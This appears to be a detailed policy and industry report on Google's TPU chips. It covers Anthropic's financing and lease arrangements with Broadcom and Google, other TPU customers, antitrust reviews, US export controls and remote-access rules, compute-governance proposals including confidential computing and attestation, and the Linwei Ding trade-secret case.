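Broadcom supplies the chips and is also helping Anthropic pay for them. An Anthropic subsidiary leases the chips from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. It can cover up to $42 billion of that rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. Anthropic receives no cash under this arrangement, although KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* describes it as a loan.

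*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes carry 9% annual interest. Each quarter, 2.25% is added to the amount owed instead of being paid in cash, so a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion if it ran for five years. The rate is 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, which would make Broadcom a part owner of its customer.

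This arrangement saves Anthropic cash while it waits for revenue. But according to KSL, Anthropic warned investors that certain defaults could both make much of the rent due immediately and limit its use of the notes to pay it.

A special-purpose vehicle, a company created for a single transaction, can own chips that Broadcom supplies. One such vehicle borrowed about $35 billion to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guaranteed up to $29 billion of the debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. A larger vehicle followed in October 2026. It will buy Broadcom accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027, according to Broadcom's press release *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Broadcom calls the chips "XPUs," a general term for custom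 accelerators, but links them to the compute agreement it had already announced, so they are almost certainly TPUs.

These sums probably pay for some of the same hardware as the lease commitments, so adding the two together would count that hardware twice. This financing also changes who owns TPUs. If more buyers use such vehicles, Google's share of all TPUs will fall even as the number of TPUs grows, and estimates that treat every TPU as Google's will become less accurate.

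### Google as Anthropic's investor and rival

Google also provides some of the money that Anthropic spends. Zinner reports that under an agreement signed in March 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion in further financing until December 2030. Anthropic can draw on the $20 billion if it meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its compute contracts with third parties, and Google can defer the part tied to revenue. Anthropic had drawn none of the $20 billion by June 30.

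Google also has an option to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic stock at the public offering price. Any purchase would reduce the $20 billion facility. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) found no sign in Anthropic's filing that Google had used the option. The 2026 agreement could bring Anthropic $30 billion in total, about a quarter of the minimum it owes Google Cloud. Google is therefore financing part of its own sales, but most of the money must come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

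Google's stake in Anthropic does not give it control. Its ownership is capped at 14.99%, although Google can waive the cap. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic partners mainly hold stock that has no votes except where the law requires them. A company owned by Anthropic's founders will have 50.1% of the general voting power, and an independent trust can elect most of the board.

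Google's influence is more likely to come from its role as a supplier. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus that Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs." It added that they might use what they learn about its business and its need for compute to compete with it. The first risk is greater when chips are scarce, and even Google is short of them. Epoch AI lists it among the companies renting capacity from SpaceX.

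Anthropic's main response is Anthropic Direct, a program in which it leases computing equipment and has partners provide the buildings and power. This reduces its dependence on Google's cloud more than its dependence on Google's technology, because the Broadcom lease is for TPUs, and Anthropic would still need new generations of the chip and the software that runs on it.

*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments to Google equal about 4% of Alphabet's annual revenue. Google could absorb the loss of that income far more easily than Anthropic could replace the chips, at least in the short term.

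### Other customers

Apple has used TPUs for training since at least 2024, when its researchers reported training a server model on 8,192 TPU v4 chips and a smaller model for phones on 2,048 v5p chips. Safe Superintelligence, the lab that former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, agreed in 2025 to use TPUs through Google Cloud. Neither company has disclosed a commitment close to the size of Anthropic's.

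OpenAI's position is less certain. Press reports in June 2025 said it had begun renting TPUs, but OpenAI replied that it was only testing them and had no plans to use them at scale. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported, citing one unnamed person, that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs, but gave no financial terms. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports* (2026) repeated the story with attribution, so it is not independent confirmation. The purchase remains a reported plan until one of the companies announces a contract.

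The Tom's Hardware article *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that Meta now uses TPUs in its data centers to serve AI models in production, with software based on TorchTPU. This use is inference, so it does not show that Meta trains its largest models on TPUs.

Oracle plans to offer TPUs through its own cloud from 2027. It says it will be the first large cloud company other than Google to do so, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). The companies announced the plan on October 27, 2026 but did not disclose the capacity, price or chip generation. A lab that rented TPUs from Oracle would be using Google's chips without renting them from Google.

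### Bargaining power and dependence

The case that TPUs weaken Nvidia's hold on AI is fairly strong. Nvidia supplied most of the compute that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had acquired by the end of 2025, while Google built the world's largest fleet mainly from its own chips. Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and manages them as "a single, fungible pool," according to the prospectus quoted by Rijo. A company that can move work between chips can credibly refuse a high price from any one supplier.

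It is hard to tell how much this saves. Anthropic blacked out the price per pod in the contracts it filed, so outsiders cannot compare its TPU costs with what it pays for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic's bargaining power is greatest before it signs a contract, because afterward it owes Google the same minimum payments even if it moves work from TPUs to GPUs.

There is also a strong case that TPUs create a new dependence, because Google sells models that compete with its customers' models. Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic, committing up to $10 billion, but based on the filing, Rijo does not count Nvidia as a rival at the frontier. A lab that replaces Nvidia's GPUs with TPUs may pay less, but it gives a direct competitor more control over its supply.

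Other custom chips reduce this problem for the largest buyers. In April 2026, Anthropic described Amazon as its primary cloud provider and training partner, and it has promised Amazon at least $110 billion. OpenAI is developing its own chip with Broadcom, and the two companies have announced a 10-gigawatt program. But Amazon, like Google, invests in Anthropic and has competing models, and Broadcom works on both the TPU and OpenAI's chip. Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financier create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect its access to compute. A smaller lab would have less choice because it could not afford to adapt its software to four kinds of chip or develop its own chip.

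### What competition authorities decided

Competition authorities on both sides of the Atlantic have examined Google's ties to Anthropic, and none has required changes to them. In November 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided not to open a full merger investigation because it did not believe Google had acquired "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that UK merger law covers.

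The US Federal Trade Commission studied Google's partnership with Anthropic alongside Amazon's with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to compute, make it harder for AI labs to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. Anthropic later described similar risks to its investors. The report did not find that any of the companies had broken the law.

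In the US antitrust case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department at first asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. The department dropped the request in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences for the AI market, so the court did not have to decide whether the stake harmed competition. The judge's decision that September did not order a sale.

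All of this happened before the agreements of 2026. The British decision is the most open to challenge, because it depended on Google's influence at the time. Google still has no ordinary voting rights at Anthropic, but Anthropic has since promised Google at least $121.3 billion and accepted financing that Google can defer if revenue falls short.

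## How export controls and oversight proposals apply to TPUs

US export rules cover AI chips based on their performance, whichever company makes them, so TPUs are covered as well as Nvidia's GPUs. Debate has centered on Nvidia because it sells chips around the world, while Google for years sent TPUs abroad only to its own data centers. The rules matter more to Google now that it is placing TPUs in other companies' data centers.

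### Which TPUs need a license

The main measure in the export controls is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. Under thresholds set in October 2023, a data center chip needs a license for export to China if its TPP is at least 4,800.

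A slower chip also needs a license if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimeters. The Commerce Department added this test to stop buyers from getting around the main limit by combining many small chips.

The table applies the formula to Google's published specifications. The last column refers to a 2026 policy on licenses for China, explained below.

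| Generation | Peak speed × bit length | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Under both 2026 limits for China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | 275 × 16 | 4,400 | about 1,200 | Yes |
| v5p | 459 × 16 | 7,344 | about 2,800 | Yes |
| Trillium | 918 × 16 | 14,688 | about 1,600 | Yes |
| Ironwood | 2,307 × 16 | 36,912 | about 7,400 | No |
| 8t | 12,600 × 4 | 50,400 | 6,528 | No |
| 8i | 10,100 × 4 | 40,400 | 8,601 | No |

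All six chips need a license. TPU v4 has a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800, but it meets the density test because its silicon measures less than 600 square millimeters, which puts its density above 7.3. The cheaper v5e has a TPP of 3,152 and would meet the density test if its silicon were smaller than about 532 square millimeters. If the silicon is larger, the chip falls into a lower tier with lighter requirements.

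TPP also avoids the confusion over number formats in Google's headline figures. Ironwood is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, but the bit length is half, so its TPP is 36,912 in both formats.

### The 2026 policy for China

Until January 2026, the Commerce Department's default was to deny licenses to export such chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, introduced case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bureau gives Nvidia's H200 as an example. Ironwood and the eighth-generation TPUs exceed both limits, though TPU 8t exceeds the bandwidth limit by only 28 gigabytes a second.

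The older TPUs are slow enough to qualify, but the other conditions fit Google's business badly. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States. Google mostly kept its older TPUs in its own buildings and rented them out. On a plain reading, its US shipments of those chips could therefore be close to zero, and so could the number it was allowed to export.

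The policy also covers only chips exported from the United States after a US laboratory has tested a sample. A TPU sent to China directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes it, would still face a presumption of denial. The applicant must show that the sale would not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from US customers, which would be hard while TPUs are scarce.

### Renting a chip instead of shipping it

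A company that rents a TPU uses it remotely, while the chip stays in the data center. The US Commerce Department had long treated the sale of computing time as a service outside the export rules, so a Chinese company could legally rent chips it could not buy. In May 2025, the department narrowed this policy with guidance that cloud providers might need a license if they knew a customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

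A broader restriction came in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying US-headquartered recipients if the exporter reports the transaction.

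This exclusion favors Google's rental business over its newer business of supplying chips. Google could probably send Ironwood chips to its own data center in Singapore without a license, but it would need one to put the same chips in a Singaporean company's data center. The separate restriction on remote access would apply if Google's site provided significant compute to a Chinese company, so its reach will depend largely on how Commerce interprets "significant."

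It is unclear when the remote access restriction takes effect. Morrison Foerster gives November 19 for the whole rule, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay. Both could be right if Commerce delayed only the part about data centers.

The rule also appears to leave a gap for TPUs inside the United States, since it would not obviously cover a Chinese company renting them in Iowa. It controls exported chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the target as remote computing through data centers in third countries. The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce explicit power over remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

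### Knowing the customer and locating the chip

Limits on renting compute work only if the cloud provider knows who its customer is. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would make US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks are based on an earlier order that is still in force, but the rule remains a proposal.

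Commerce has since put similar duties into individual licenses. Under the January 2026 policy, a Chinese buyer must screen its remote users, and the exporter must list any of those users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. These duties apply only to chips exported under such a license, so they do not cover Google's own cloud.

Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced chips to include a way of verifying the chips' location. In one method, a server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. This would add little for TPUs in Google's own buildings, but it could reveal whether somebody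 had moved a TPU out of a customer's data center.

### Google's position and the reply to it

Google supports the aims of export controls but has objected to the burden they impose. It objected mainly to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule required licenses for advanced chips almost worldwide and capped the number that most countries could receive. US cloud companies could get a general authorization to build abroad, but they had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies.

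In March 2025 comments on the Trump administration's planned AI strategy, Google warned that the rule could undermine US competitiveness by imposing "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers." It also asked for more resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security and faster licensing. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it.

Anthropic, already a TPU customer, supported the Diffusion Rule in April 2025 and asked for a lower limit on the chips that buyers in many countries could get without a license, because smugglers could exploit small orders. It argued that the US should protect its lead in computing power. Other defenders of strict controls added that Chinese chipmakers could not produce enough to replace American supplies, so foreign buyers had few alternatives.

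Google's complaint about the burden was fair, since the limits applied directly to companies with data centers in many countries. Its argument about competitiveness is weaker while chips are scarce, because Google would have found users at home for the TPUs it could not send abroad. If supply catches up with demand, strict controls will cost more in lost sales.

### The case for governing AI through compute

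Export controls limit who gets chips, but some researchers want to use chips to oversee AI development more generally. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms for four reasons. Large data centers are detectable because they need so much equipment and power. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Chips can be counted and their performance measured. Only a few companies can make them.

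Governments could use these properties to see who is developing powerful models, direct compute toward safer or more useful work, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues also warn that such powers could invade privacy, entrench powerful companies and governments, and become less effective as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, assigns much of the work of oversight to companies that rent out compute. They would secure the systems, keep records, verify what customers do and act against violations. The paper argues that providers can often use the records they already hold for billing and operations to distinguish training from inference and estimate the compute used, without looking at a customer's data.

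A TPU pod shows how such an estimate could work. Suppose a customer rents all 9,216 chips of an Ironwood pod for 30 days. At peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the pod could perform at most:

2.13 × 10^19 FLOP/s × 2.59 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Google could therefore rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP without knowing anything about the model, as long as the customer used 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the maximum doubles to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so whether Google could rule out such a run may depend on the number format. A customer could also split a run between providers, and Google sees only the work on its own systems.

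### When the overseer is a competitor

TPUs in Google's buildings suit this kind of oversight well. Google knows where each one is, controls its power and network, and can cut off a customer within moments. But these powers would also let Google learn when a rival was starting a large training run and how big it was. Google would have a commercial reason to be stricter with that rival than with itself. A law could reduce the problem by sending the records to a regulator, setting the reporting threshold in advance and leaving shutdown decisions to officials.

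Google's own models would be harder to oversee through the cloud. Such oversight assumes that the provider and the developer are separate companies, but Google trains Gemini on chips that it designs, owns and operates, so no outside provider could report an undeclared training run. A regulator could check Google's chip count against production records from TSMC and Broadcom, or against memory deliveries. That would show how much compute Google had but not what it was doing with it.

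Supplying TPUs to other companies reduces Google's power over its rivals, but it spreads the information a regulator would need among companies such as Meta and Oracle. The TPUs that Anthropic leases can involve four different companies: the owner, the supplier, the data center provider and the user. A know-your-customer rule for cloud providers might cover none of them, because they may not be selling cloud computing. Rules for such data centers would have to apply to whoever operates the chips.

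### What a confidential TPU hides and what it could prove

The TPU 8tx, Google's system for confidential inference, makes it harder for an operator to see what a customer is doing. Computers can encrypt data in storage or in transit, but they usually have to decrypt it to process it, and whoever controls the machine might read it then. Confidential computing keeps that data in a protected part of the hardware that the operator's software cannot read.

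According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, the 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t but has AMD host processors instead of Google's own. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* explains that prompts, model weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, while hardware isolation protects them as the TPU runs. In Gibson (2026), *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*, Google's Mark Lohmeyer says customers need to keep their data private "even from the underlying infrastructure."

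An operator of an 8tx system might therefore be unable to tell whether a customer was running a stolen model or using a model to write malware. The operator could still estimate total compute by counting chips and hours and measuring electricity, and could still switch the machine off. For now, the 8tx is unlikely to be used to hide frontier training, because Google Cloud describes it as a system for inference and small-scale training.

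The same technology could give an inspector stronger evidence. It relies on attestation, in which the hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key. A customer checks the signature and sends its model only if the machine and software are the ones it expects. In the 8tx, the AMD host also checks the identity and security settings of each TPU before giving it access to protected memory.

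A developer and a regulator could agree on a program that counts the operations in a training run or records a digital fingerprint of the model. Attestation could then show the regulator that this exact program had run, without revealing the weights. Google has not announced such a feature. It would not cover chips outside the system, so a developer could submit accurate records from one data center and train secretly in another.

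It is also unclear how far outsiders can trust these checks. TechRadar reports that key security details of the 8tx remain unpublished. In Private AI Compute, an earlier Google service that protects data from Pixel phones, Google itself verifies the machines (InfoQ, 2025). The 8tx also relies on a second company, AMD, for hardware, but an inspector would still need to examine Google's part. Select customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centers, where it could protect a lab's weights from the building's operator.

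### The theft of TPU designs

Controls on chips do not stop people from copying the designs, as the case of Linwei Ding shows. Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered the architecture of Google's TPU and GPU systems, the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and a custom network card. Tom's Hardware reports that they also included low-level TPU specifications and instruction sets.

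According to the original 2024 indictment, Ding copied material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google found the earlier uploads only after it began investigating him in December 2023. By then he had discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and had founded another, telling potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

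The trial concerned 105 documents. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that, according to prosecutors, expert witnesses testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for such a machine. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

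On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the other seven (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets, according to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government."

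On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

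The case shows weak internal security more clearly than it shows damage to Google's lead. One employee with ordinary tools copied secrets for about a year, but MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that defense lawyers cited Chhabria's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product. A more capable thief would still need a factory able to make the chip. US rules already require chip factories to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip, and the November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Stolen software and network designs are harder to contain because a company could adapt them to chips it already has.
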